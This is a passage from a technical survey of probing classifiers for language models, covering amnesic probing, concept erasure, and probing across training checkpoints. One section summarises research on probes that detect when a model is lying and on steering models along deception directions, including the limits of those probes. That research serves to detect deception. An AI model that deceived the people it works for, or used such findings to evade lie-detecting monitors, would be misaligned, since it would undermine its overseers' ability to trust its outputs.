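The step size $\eta$ was 0.5. For a logistic probe with weights $w$ that gives the correct grammatical number a probability of $p$, the step moves the state by $0.5(1-p)$ times $w$, towards the correct answer. The factor is 0.3 at $p = 0.4$ and 0.025 at $p = 0.95$, so the state hardly changes if the probe already gave the correct answer a high probability. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", it had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but with the correction "suggests" was clearly more probable.

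Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The network's general ability to predict words hardly changed when the group checked it on a small collection of sentences. The paper calls the increase large, but on the 41 ordinary sentences it was a net gain of three correct answers. The net gain of 18 on the 369 nonsense sentences is better evidence. An arbitrary disturbance would hardly improve agreement, so the network probably responds to the direction the probe found. It is harder to tell from this experiment how much the network relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

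### Properties that are useless for the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed the training data rather than the vectors. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built two similar control datasets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

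The table gives the accuracy of an MLP probe on sentence vectors from a BiLSTM that averages its states. Chance is 50%.

| Property | GloVe word vectors: ordinary data | Control data | Random initial word vectors: ordinary data | Control data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probe did about equally well whether or not the property could help with the task. Its accuracy fell sharply when the networks started with random word vectors instead of pretrained GloVe vectors, so much of that accuracy had come from GloVe. Even with random vectors, accuracy stayed above chance and was nearly the same for data where the property could help and data where it couldn't.

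In a further experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had a network decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into half the strings at random. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate when the network's state was smaller, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information the task doesn't require.

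High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network's task required the property. But the experiment doesn't show that the networks trained on ordinary data ignored tense, because nobody knows how much tense helps with the ordinary task. The control data also probably included some sentences with other values, since the program that sorted the sentences agreed with the existing probing labels on only 88% to 89% of them.

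### Amnesic probing

A more direct test is to delete the property from the vectors and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the 12-layer BERT and its original task of predicting words. They deleted properties by iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel and others had published the same year:

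1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions as well, and continue until a new probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Give the remaining vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

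For a single direction $w$, step 2 computes

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

If a vector is (3, 1, 2) and a probe's weights are (1, 1, 0), the weighted sum is 4 and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 2, so the method subtracts 4/2 = 2 times (1, 1, 0) and leaves (1, −1, 2). The weighted sum becomes zero for this and every other vector, so this probe can no longer distinguish between them. A probe with different weights might still succeed, so the procedure has to repeat.

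Removing any directions could harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages for BERT's last layer, with the word it has to predict left unmasked in the input.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted: before | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
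| Type of dependency link | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries most clearly show the gap between what a probe finds and what the model uses. A probe finds them with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet BERT's output layer predicts words marginally better without that information. Parts of speech and entities do matter to the model, since deleting information about them hurts its predictions far more than deleting random directions.

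The result for dependency links is much weaker than the 87-point drop suggests. The method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing that many at random already causes a drop of 82 points.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance. They print the rank correlation as 8.5, which must mean 0.085. But in their table, the properties fall in the same order by damage as by number of directions removed, from dependency links at the top to phrase ends at the bottom. Subtracting the damage done by removing random directions raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy to 0.58. With only six properties, neither correlation is distinguishable from chance, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence for the conclusion. Elazar and colleagues don't rank the properties by importance, because the method removes a different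 number of directions for each.

### Hidden words and earlier layers

BERT learned to predict hidden words, so the group repeated the test with the words hidden. Accuracy started at about 57%. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced it to 33.3%, while removing random directions reduced it to 54.6%. Removing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use them slightly after all. For dependency links, the procedure removed 820 directions, more than the vectors have, and random removal lowered accuracy by the same amount.

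Losing part-of-speech information affected some words far more than others. Accuracy on hidden words fell from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" in one sentence and "final" instead of "a" in another. This makes sense because knowing that a word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

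Elazar and colleagues also deleted properties from earlier layers and ran the later layers on the altered output. When they deleted the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The information must have survived in a form that linear probes could not read, and later layers made it readable again. Deletion harmed word prediction most at layer 11, although the pipeline of Tenney and colleagues puts parts of speech near the bottom. When the words were hidden, it did the most harm at layer 12 and around layer 3. Deleting a property from a layer where it is easy to extract therefore does not necessarily do much harm.

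### Deleting the wrong features

Amnesic probing assumes that the probe's directions represent only the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption can fail when the property correlates with the model's task, even if the property has its own features and a probe could reach perfect accuracy with those alone.

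Their example is a classifier that predicts people's professions and should ignore gender. Each person's vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for one profession and −1 for the other, and the second is positive for one gender and negative for the other. The six people's vectors are (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, −3) and the same three with all signs reversed, so profession and gender have matching signs for four of the six people. The classifier uses only the first number and is always right.

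A gender probe could be perfect with the second number alone. But probes of the type that Elazar and colleagues used, linear support vector machines, look for the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. With the second number alone, that distance is 1. If the probe weighs both numbers equally, it is 1.41, so the probe chooses the direction (1, 1), which mixes gender with profession. Removing this direction has the following effect on the people in the first profession:

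| Vector before | Vector after | Profession classifier |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | undecided |
| (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) | wrong |
| (1, −3) | (2, −2) | right |

The classifier's answers did not depend on gender before, but now they differ by gender among people with the same profession. Most people's gender can still be predicted from the remaining numbers, so a second round would delete those too and leave (0, 0) for everyone.

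Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on real data. They trained classifiers on examples in which the unwanted property never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. They then applied INLP, which should have made no difference. On natural language inference, where the property was the presence of words such as "never", accuracy fell to chance whenever the property correlated with the answer. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers relied on the property.

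The random directions in amnesic probing do not guard against this mistake, because a feature that correlates with the property may matter far more than a random one. Elazar and colleagues also used a more direct control. After deleting a property, they gave BERT the correct label as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3% for the 12 part-of-speech tags, but only to 73.8% for dependency links. They took incomplete recovery as a sign that the method had deleted more than the property. Full recovery is evidence against this, but not proof, because retraining might also have repaired damage to other features.

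### Erasing a property exactly

One response to these problems is to delete less. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) does this with a formula instead of a series of probes. The goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the property does better than one that ignores the vector and always gives the same answer. This holds when the covariance between the vectors and the property is zero. For a property with two values, that means both groups have the same average vector.

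Many changes would achieve this, and the formula picks the smallest. It is simplest in the version for data where the label $Z$ of each vector $X$ is known:

$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z])$$

Here $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between vectors and labels, and $\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}$ is the inverse of the labels' variance (or a substitute where no inverse exists). In the example with six people, labelling the genders 1 and −1 gives a covariance of (0.33, 2) and a variance of 1. The formula subtracts (0.33, 2) from the vectors of one gender and adds it to those of the other. For the three people in the table, the first number becomes 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33, so the profession classifier still classifies everyone correctly. The main version of the method doesn't need labels for new data, and it also keeps all six answers the same.

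*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies the method to vectors from large pretrained models and notes that it removes at most one direction for a property with two values. The method can therefore do much less accidental damage than INLP, which needed to remove 22 and 36 directions for phrase boundaries, and it doesn't require choosing when to stop.

Exact erasure can still alter other properties that correlate with the erased one. In the example, it changed the number for profession because profession partly predicts gender, and the formula removes everything that predicts gender linearly. A later method, SPLINCE, also requires the covariance between the vectors and the task's labels to stay the same. Non-linear information also survives erasure, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can rank the two groups better than chance after their averages are equal.

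### What a model learns to use next

A property that a model doesn't use now may become important when the model learns a new task. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) began with a puzzle about BERT. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy. Yet a version fine-tuned (trained further) for inference accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because all the words match.

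They suspected that a model relies on whichever feature is easier to extract, unless the training data contain enough evidence against doing so. To test this, they built 20 datasets for judging whether sentences are grammatical. In each, a target feature always gave the right answer, and a spurious feature usually accompanied it. For example, the target feature might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature that the noun just before the verb is singular. They then added ungrammatical sentences that had only the spurious feature, and recorded how many a model needed before it answered almost perfectly.

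They measured extractability with Voita and Titov's online codelength, divided the spurious feature's codelength by the target's, and compared this ratio with the number of counterexamples the model needed. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 (a Transformer from Google) and −0.50 for GPT-2. In most cases the ratio predicted the outcome better than the extractability of either feature alone.

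Amnesic probing measures something different, which may explain why it seems to contradict this result. Elazar and colleagues tested which information BERT uses in its original task, while Lovering and colleagues tested which features a model adopts when it learns a new one. Lovering and colleagues also trained all the model's weights when they measured codelength, so their measure is closer to how quickly the model learns a feature than to how easily an ordinary probe reads it from a fixed model. That makes the correlation less surprising. They state that they have not shown that extractability causes the preference.

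A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), found the same preference in models that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

Extractability after fine-tuning is a poorer guide to whether a model uses a feature. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) discusses a finding by Mendelson and Belinkov that spurious features were easier to extract from models whose training data had been balanced to make those features useless. The paper attributes this to some spurious features combining with others to form features the model needs. The word "not" is a plausible example. It is an unreliable sign of contradiction but essential to a sentence's meaning, so a probe will find it in any model that understands the sentence.

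### Probes for deception

Researchers now train similar probes to detect when a large language model is lying. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested several on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and others. They placed each of 306 true facts after an instruction stating that the assistant is honest, and again after one stating that it is deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or not, and trained the probes on the model's vectors for the remaining words. Those words were the same in both cases, so any difference in the vectors had to come from the instruction.

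Three of the five probes had an AUC of 1.0 on new facts in the same format, but the best reached only 0.722 on two other datasets combined. Almost all the probes did well on one of these, where the honest and deceptive answers were again identical and only the background information differed. In the other, the model played characters with a reason to lie and the answers differed, and no probe exceeded 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio report that the original probe scored 0.964 on the same role-playing data with a 70-billion-parameter model, and suggest that model size explains the difference.

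Such a probe may have learned to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when both instructions are equally common:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

Here $d$ is the share of answers that are lies under each instruction. If the model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% when told to deceive, the labels agree in only 77.5% of cases. In that paper's experiments, probes trained on the instructions did not consistently give higher scores to actual lies.

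Bajwa and Poesio also added the directions to the model's vectors to test whether they affect the model. The direction from logistic regression, which detected deception best on the unfamiliar data, had either little effect or the wrong effect on how the model judged an honest conversation. The difference between the average honest and average deceptive vectors worked much better, making the model more likely to call the assistant in that conversation deceptive. But it hardly changed how deceptive the model's own answers were. On the role-playing data, their average rating moved by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. Another language model gave the ratings, and nobody compared them with human judgements.

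Deleting parts of a probe's direction can show which parts affect the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a truth probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into features. They then ranked the features by how strongly small changes to them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 of the 100 features most important to the probe were among the 100 that most affected the answer. Deleting features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features.

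The contrast is partly a result of the method, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their effect on the answer. It also shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when they selected the features on one half of the data and deleted them on the other. Most of the changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, so the deletion did not make the model more honest.

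*Rift* (2026) reports the opposite failure. A direction separated lies from honest answers with an AUC of 0.93, but adding it to the vectors of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not make the model lie coherently. Subtracting it from a lying model's vectors restored the truth in none of eight cases. The model may still use the direction. A lie also needs a false answer, which adding the direction may not supply. And if the instruction to deceive is still in the input, later layers may rebuild what the subtraction removed, as BERT did with parts of speech.

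## Probing during training, 2018 to 2026

Most of the experiments described so far studied a finished model, sometimes comparing it with an untrained copy. From 2018, researchers also probed networks at many points during training to see when a property appears and whether models learn some kinds of knowledge before others. Probes for grammar typically neared their final scores early, while the models went on improving. But a probe's accuracy can level off either because the model has stopped learning the property or because the probe has no room left to improve, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

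### A new probe for every checkpoint

To follow a property during training, the experimenter saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at different steps. For each checkpoint, the experimenter runs the probing data through the model, stores the vectors and trains a new probe on them. The probes' scores, plotted against training time, form a learning curve for the property, starting with the untrained network's score at step zero. Each checkpoint needs its own probe because training keeps changing the directions in which the vectors store information, so a probe trained on one checkpoint may fail on the next even if the information is still there.

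Conneau and colleagues plotted such curves for their sentence encoders, measuring once per epoch (pass through the training data). For the translation encoders, they compared the curves with BLEU, which scores a translation by how much of its wording also appears in a human translation. On most of the ten probing tasks, the curves flattened early while BLEU kept rising. The curves for French and Finnish were also very similar, although BLEU was consistently higher for French. The later gains in translation must have come from something these tasks did not measure, possibly in the decoder, which they did not probe.

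Three tasks behaved differently. Accuracy kept improving on word content, declined on sentence length, and stayed mostly flat on spotting a replaced word (SOMO). Conneau and colleagues suggested that networks tend to forget superficial features like length as they learn deeper properties.

The curves start after the first epoch, so they probably miss the largest changes. Accuracy on word content was 30 points lower for the finished French encoder than for the untrained one. If it rose after the first epoch, it must have dropped by more than 30 points during that epoch. Accuracy on sentence length ended 7 points higher than in the untrained encoder, so it must have risen by more than 7 points before it declined. Later studies avoided this problem by saving more checkpoints early in training.

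### Comparing a language model with a tagger

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, followed a two-layer LSTM language model through 50 epochs of training on Wikipedia. They compared it with separate LSTMs trained as taggers instead of relying on probes. Each tagger predicted a label for the next word, as a language model predicts the word itself. The labels were parts of speech, semantic tags and topics, with the topic being which of 100 Wikipedia articles the word came from. They reasoned that if the language model encodes a category, its vectors should resemble those of a network trained to predict that category.

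They measured the resemblance by singular vector canonical correlation analysis, a method that Raghu and others had introduced in *SVCCA* (2017). Both networks process the same words, which gives two sets of vectors. The first step removes directions in which the vectors hardly vary, keeping 99% of the variance. The next step looks for a weighted sum of one network's numbers and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over all the words:

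$$\rho = \frac{\langle w^\top A,\; v^\top B\rangle}{\lVert w^\top A\rVert\,\lVert v^\top B\rVert}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ contain the two networks' vectors, one column per word, and $w$ and $v$ are the weights. The method then finds more pairs of sums in the same way, and the similarity of the two networks is the average correlation across the pairs.

For example, suppose that two networks have vectors of two numbers and process four words:

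| Word | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |

The first number in network 1 correlates with the first number in network 2 at only 0.71. But subtracting network 1's second number from its first gives 1, −1, −1, 1, which is network 2's first number, and adding the two gives network 2's second number. Both correlations are then 1, so the similarity is 1. The networks contain the same information and differ only in how they arrange it.

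Two language models that differed only in their random starting weights reached a similarity of about 0.64, which Saphra and Lopez treated as the practical maximum. For a lower bound, they trained taggers on shuffled labels. The similarity was still above zero, probably because the structure of the text shapes any network trained on it.

In the LSTM layers, the language model was most similar to the part-of-speech tagger, less similar to the semantic taggers and least similar to the topic tagger. Similarity to the topic tagger also took longest to stabilise. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learns parts of speech early and continues to learn about topics later, as it gets better at remembering distant words.

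The result for topics is hard to interpret, however, because the language model was consistently more similar to the tagger trained on shuffled topics than to the one trained on real topics. The ranking also depends on which word the taggers label. When they labelled the current word instead of the next one, the coarse part-of-speech tagger no longer came first.

### Why they rejected probes

Saphra and Lopez also trained ordinary probes with one non-linear layer after each epoch. The scores hardly changed during training, although the model's predictions improved and its vectors changed considerably. They concluded that such probes are "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics". They argued that a probe may memorise the most frequent tag for each word, which it can do at any stage of training. Its score also depends on its architecture. For instance, an LSTM layer interprets a word's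 vector in context, while a probe without access to the context may fail to extract the same information. Probing also took days instead of hours, because every layer needs a new probe at every checkpoint, while a single tagger can be compared with all of them.

The curves may also be flat because the model had learned to distinguish parts of speech before the first measurement. In that case, even an ideal probe would have produced a flat curve. The first measurement came after a full epoch of 227 million tokens (words and punctuation marks). Each update used 40 sequences of 35 tokens, so training had already updated the weights about 162,000 times.

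Similarity can also change while what the model encodes about the tags stays the same, because similarity is an average over many directions, most of which may have nothing to do with parts of speech. The measure is more sensitive than a probe's accuracy but less specific.

### Grammar, facts and reasoning in RoBERTa

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, covered a wider range of knowledge. (This is Leo Liu, not the Nelson Liu who led the 2019 study of ELMo and BERT.) They trained their own 125-million-parameter copy of RoBERTa for a million updates. They saved about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 updates and more often during the first 12,800.

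They ran five published test collections on every checkpoint. Only one of these trains a classifier. The others use the model's own predictions, for example by checking which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability. The last column gives the share of training completed when the model reached 97% of its best score.

| Collection | Example | Method | 97% of best score |
|---|---|---|---|
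| Linguistic probes from the 2019 study | tagging "stock" as a noun | linear probe | after 20% |
| BLiMP (grammar) | "These casseroles disgust Kayla", not "disgusts" | choice between sentences | after 36% |
| LAMA (facts and common sense) | "You can use ___ to bathe your dog" | filling in a word | mostly after more than half |
| CAT (common sense) | money can buy cars, not stars | choice between sentences | mostly after more than half |
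| oLMpics (reasoning) | "A chicken ___ has horns" | choice of "never", "always" and so on | many tasks never learned |

The model learned grammar quickly and steadily, and facts and common sense more slowly. Its performance on reasoning was erratic. It did no better than guessing when comparing the sizes of objects, and it scored highest on the "never" or "always" questions before any training. Its score on a task about negated antonyms rose, fell and rose again.

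The 97% mark is easier to reach on tests where an untrained model already does well. If a probe scores 60% on the untrained model and 95% at its best, it passes the mark at 92.2%, after 92% of its total gain. A test of facts that starts near zero passes it only after about 97% of its gain. This bias can't explain the whole difference, because most of the CAT tests also start at about 50%, the score for guessing between two sentences, but were still slow to reach the mark.

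Unlike the other tests, the linear linguistic probes learn from labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on other kinds of text, scores on these probes changed less than scores on BLiMP. They suspected that the probes' own training had made up for some of what the model lacked. BLiMP is therefore better evidence that the model learns grammar before facts. On most BLiMP tests, RoBERTa learned at least as fast as on the linguistic probes.

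Fine-tuning confirmed that the model kept learning useful things after its scores on the linguistic probes had levelled off. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 14 of the checkpoints on eight standard benchmarks. The model reached 97% of its best score on judging grammaticality after 16% of training. It took longer to learn the Winograd Schema Challenge than any of the collections of probes. The challenge involves identifying what a pronoun refers to, which often requires common sense. On the inference benchmark MNLI, performance dropped towards the end of training.

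A similar 2020 study of ALBERT by Chiang, Huang and Lee found, according to Liu and colleagues, that neither linguistic nor factual knowledge generally improves as training continues. Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results on facts to the choice of test. Chiang and colleagues used part of T-REx, a set of facts on which RoBERTa's scores also levelled off quickly, while its scores on two other sets kept rising.

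### Training time and amount of text

In a single training run, the number of updates and the amount of text the model has read grow together, so the learning curve can't show which one matters. Zhang, Warstadt and others separated the two in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) by comparing finished models trained on collections of different sizes. According to Liu and colleagues, about 10 million words were enough for 90% of the improvement on syntactic probes, but models trained on small collections did worse on common sense.

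RoBERTa shows how different the two quantities are. At roughly 127,000 tokens per update, the copy trained by Liu and colleagues had processed 10 million words after about 100 updates. Its linguistic probes reached the 97% mark only after 200,000 updates, or some 25 billion tokens. The studies used different tests and thresholds, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of more than a thousandfold. A model can evidently learn most of the syntax that such probes detect from a small amount of text, if training repeats that text many times.

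Liu and colleagues also varied the text, training separate models on 12 gigabytes each of Wikipedia, news and stories. The order of learning stayed the same, but the scores differed. Scores on factual knowledge depended most on the source, and the model trained on stories learned very few facts. It also did worst on common sense, although researchers often use stories to study it.

Tripling the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes brought no substantial improvement on any type of knowledge. Adding news and stories to reach 36 gigabytes did bring substantial improvement, and Liu and colleagues suggest that diversity may matter more than quantity. The experiment supports this, but adding the news and stories increased both diversity and quantity, and a run with 36 gigabytes from a single source would have separated their effects. All the runs also had the same number of updates, so the model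 went over the smallest collection about 140 times and the mixed one about 16 times.

### When a flat curve is uninformative

A powerful probe can score close to its maximum before the language model has been trained. In a pilot experiment, Liu and colleagues tried MLP probes on the linguistic tasks, and some of their scores on a RoBERTa with random weights were almost as high as any they reached later. Their curves would have suggested that the model learned nothing about grammar. The study therefore used linear probes, which start lower and leave room for improvement. This room still differs between tasks, so a task with a high initial score can seem to level off earlier than a harder one.

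Codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, can still change when accuracy no longer does, because it also falls when the probe becomes more confident about correct tags. Voita and Titov introduced the measure for finished models. In 2023, Müller-Eberstein and others applied it to checkpoints, together with a measure of whether the information moves. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and uses it on a much larger set of training runs.

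They tested seven properties, from parts of speech to sentiment, with a linear probe on a weighted mix of all layers. They recorded three measures at each checkpoint:

- The F1 score measures how well the probe predicts the labels.
- The codelength ratio divides the codelength by that of the same model before training, so lower values are better.
- The subspace angle compares the probes from two consecutive checkpoints, and ranges from 0° if they use the same directions to 90° if their directions are perpendicular.

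For two probes with a single direction each, $u$ and $v$, the angle $\theta$ is given by

$$\cos\theta = \frac{|u^\top v|}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose that at one checkpoint all nouns have the vector (1, 0) and all verbs (−1, 0), and that at the next they have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A new probe trained at each checkpoint classifies every word correctly, so accuracy and codelength needn't change, but the angle between the two probes is 90°. The model still separates nouns from verbs, but along a different direction.

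### Fifty training runs

Conneau, Saphra, Liu and their colleagues had followed only one training run of each model or encoder, so chance events in that run could have shaped their curves. Van der Wal and colleagues trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training text. Each run consisted of 143,000 updates of about 2 million tokens each, with 154 checkpoints spaced most closely at the start.

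F1 and codelength changed in much the same way across all model sizes. Both began to improve around update 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and were mostly stable from update 10,000, after about 20 billion. RoBERTa had needed a similar amount of text (25 billion tokens) but twenty times as many updates, because each of its updates used far less text. The similar token counts may be a coincidence, since the tests and thresholds were different.

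Codelength therefore did not reveal a long period of hidden learning in these models. At the end of training, the ratios for syntactic tasks were similar across model sizes, but the two largest models' ratios were 5 to 10 percentage points better on tasks such as entities and sentiment.

The probes' scores had settled by update 10,000, but the directions they used were still changing. The angles rose until about update 1,000, stayed high until 10,000 and then shrank to around 20° by the end. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the angles roughly follow the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, so some of this movement may have little to do with language. The gaps between checkpoints also grow until update 1,000, which could explain part of the early rise. Some of the final 20° may come from the probes themselves, and comparing two probes trained on the same checkpoint with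 different seeds would provide a baseline.

Trajectories for models of different sizes correlated at 0.94 for the angles, 0.98 for codelength and 0.99 for F1, and the researchers concluded that small models are a good guide to larger ones. However, each trajectory joins the results for all seven tasks, so the correlations are high partly because some tasks are easier than others in every model and scores rise over time. The largest model also had only 410 million parameters.

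Different seeds gave similar curves in all but two of the 50 runs. Those two, both among the ten models with 410 million parameters, had sudden jumps in training loss, and their accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped. A researcher with only one of those two runs might have mistaken its failure for a normal phase of learning.

### Word identity in OLMo-2 and Pythia

The ceiling is a greater problem in larger models. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, each with about 7 billion parameters, for a word's inflection and its lexeme. Accuracy on inflection was already high at the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly afterwards. Selectivity for inflection, the difference between this accuracy and accuracy on a control task with random labels, rose rapidly at first and then stayed almost constant.

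Selectivity is the accuracy on inflection minus the control score, and the accuracy hardly changed, so most of the rise must have come from a fall in the control score. The probe became worse at memorising a random label for each word, presumably because the vectors identified words less clearly. The same effect made ELMo's second layer more selective than its first. The rise in selectivity therefore doesn't show that the models were still learning about inflection.

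The results for lexemes support the same conclusion. Accuracy was highest at early checkpoints and tended to decline with further training, while selectivity slowly increased, especially in the middle and later layers. Accuracy on the control task must therefore have fallen faster than accuracy on the real task. For example, if real accuracy drops from 95% to 85% and control accuracy from 95% to 82%, selectivity rises from 0 to 3 points although the probe does worse on both tasks. One possible reason is that the models lost some of the difference between forms such as "walk" and "walked" while keeping what they have in common. This would hurt the control task more, because it gives the two forms unrelated labels. However, selectivity for lexemes rose only slightly and stayed close to zero overall.

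### Adding noise when accuracy is flat

Reblitz-Richardson proposes a different way to see past the ceiling. He followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model over its first 36,000 updates, with a checkpoint every 1,000. A linear probe that distinguished moral from neutral sentences reached 94% accuracy by update 4,000 and then stayed at about 95%. He therefore added random noise to the vectors and recorded how much the probe could tolerate. The critical noise $\sigma^*$ is the smallest tested amount at which accuracy falls below 60%:

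$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma : \text{accuracy on } h + \varepsilon < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

He calls a representation fragile if this value is low. Suppose a probe classifies every sentence correctly and each vector is at distance 1 from the boundary between the classes. Noise of $\sigma = 1$ leaves 84% of the answers correct, and accuracy falls to 60% at about $\sigma = 4$. If training doubles the distance, accuracy without noise stays at 100%, but the critical noise doubles to about 8. Doubling every number in the vectors would also double the critical noise, although the classes would be no more distinct relative to the size of the vectors.

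This second effect mattered more in the experiment. The average critical noise fell from 18.3 at update 4,000 to 4.7 at update 36,000, while accuracy showed no comparable change. When Reblitz-Richardson adjusted for the size of the vectors, the values were 13.8 and 15.0, so the decline disappeared. The paper reports this control, but the result undermines its claim that fragility reveals continued learning in this model.

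The measure did somewhat better in a comparison of fine-tuned models. Accuracy was practically the same after training on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on unrelated text. The model trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, both before and after the adjustment. However, the adjustment reduced its difference from the fables model to about a third of the original size, which was only just distinguishable from zero.

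The same paper has evidence on the order of learning that is relevant to all these studies. It tested four probes on telling apart pairs of sentences, and tested a simple classifier on the same task using only the words, without the model.

| What distinguishes the pair | Example | Words alone | Update at which the probe reaches 70% | Probe at update 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 | 96.0% |
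| One positive or negative word | "excellent" or "terrible" | 80% | 2,000 | 97.6% |
| A mild word that changes the moral meaning | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" | 63% | 5,000 | 76.9% |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | "handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77.4% |

Grammar comes last here, whereas it came first in RoBERTa. The more that individual words gave away a probe's answer, the sooner the probe reached 70%, and Reblitz-Richardson concedes that these times alone don't separate what the model has learned from how easy the task is. The grammar probe was also at a disadvantage because it received the average of all the vectors in a sentence, which makes two swapped words hard to detect. The difference between the last two rows is uncertain too. Over four random splits of the data, the third probe reached 70% at update 4,000 twice and at 7,000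 twice, and the grammar probe was tested on only one split.

Reblitz-Richardson's transfer test, in which the probe classifies a kind of sentence pair it was not trained on, is better evidence. Accuracy was 55% before the model was trained, 67% at update 2,000 and about 82% from update 9,000, compared with roughly 60% for the classifier that used only words. Since the words alone can't explain this rise, the model probably learned to combine them during that period. He describes three other standard controls, including one with paraphrased sentences, but did not run them. The paraphrases would have shown whether the result depends on how he worded the pairs.

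### Morphology before meaning?

Some recent studies of checkpoints train no probes. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. For morphology (the forms of words), they compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop rules out sentences such as "I love book reviews", in which "book" is correct.

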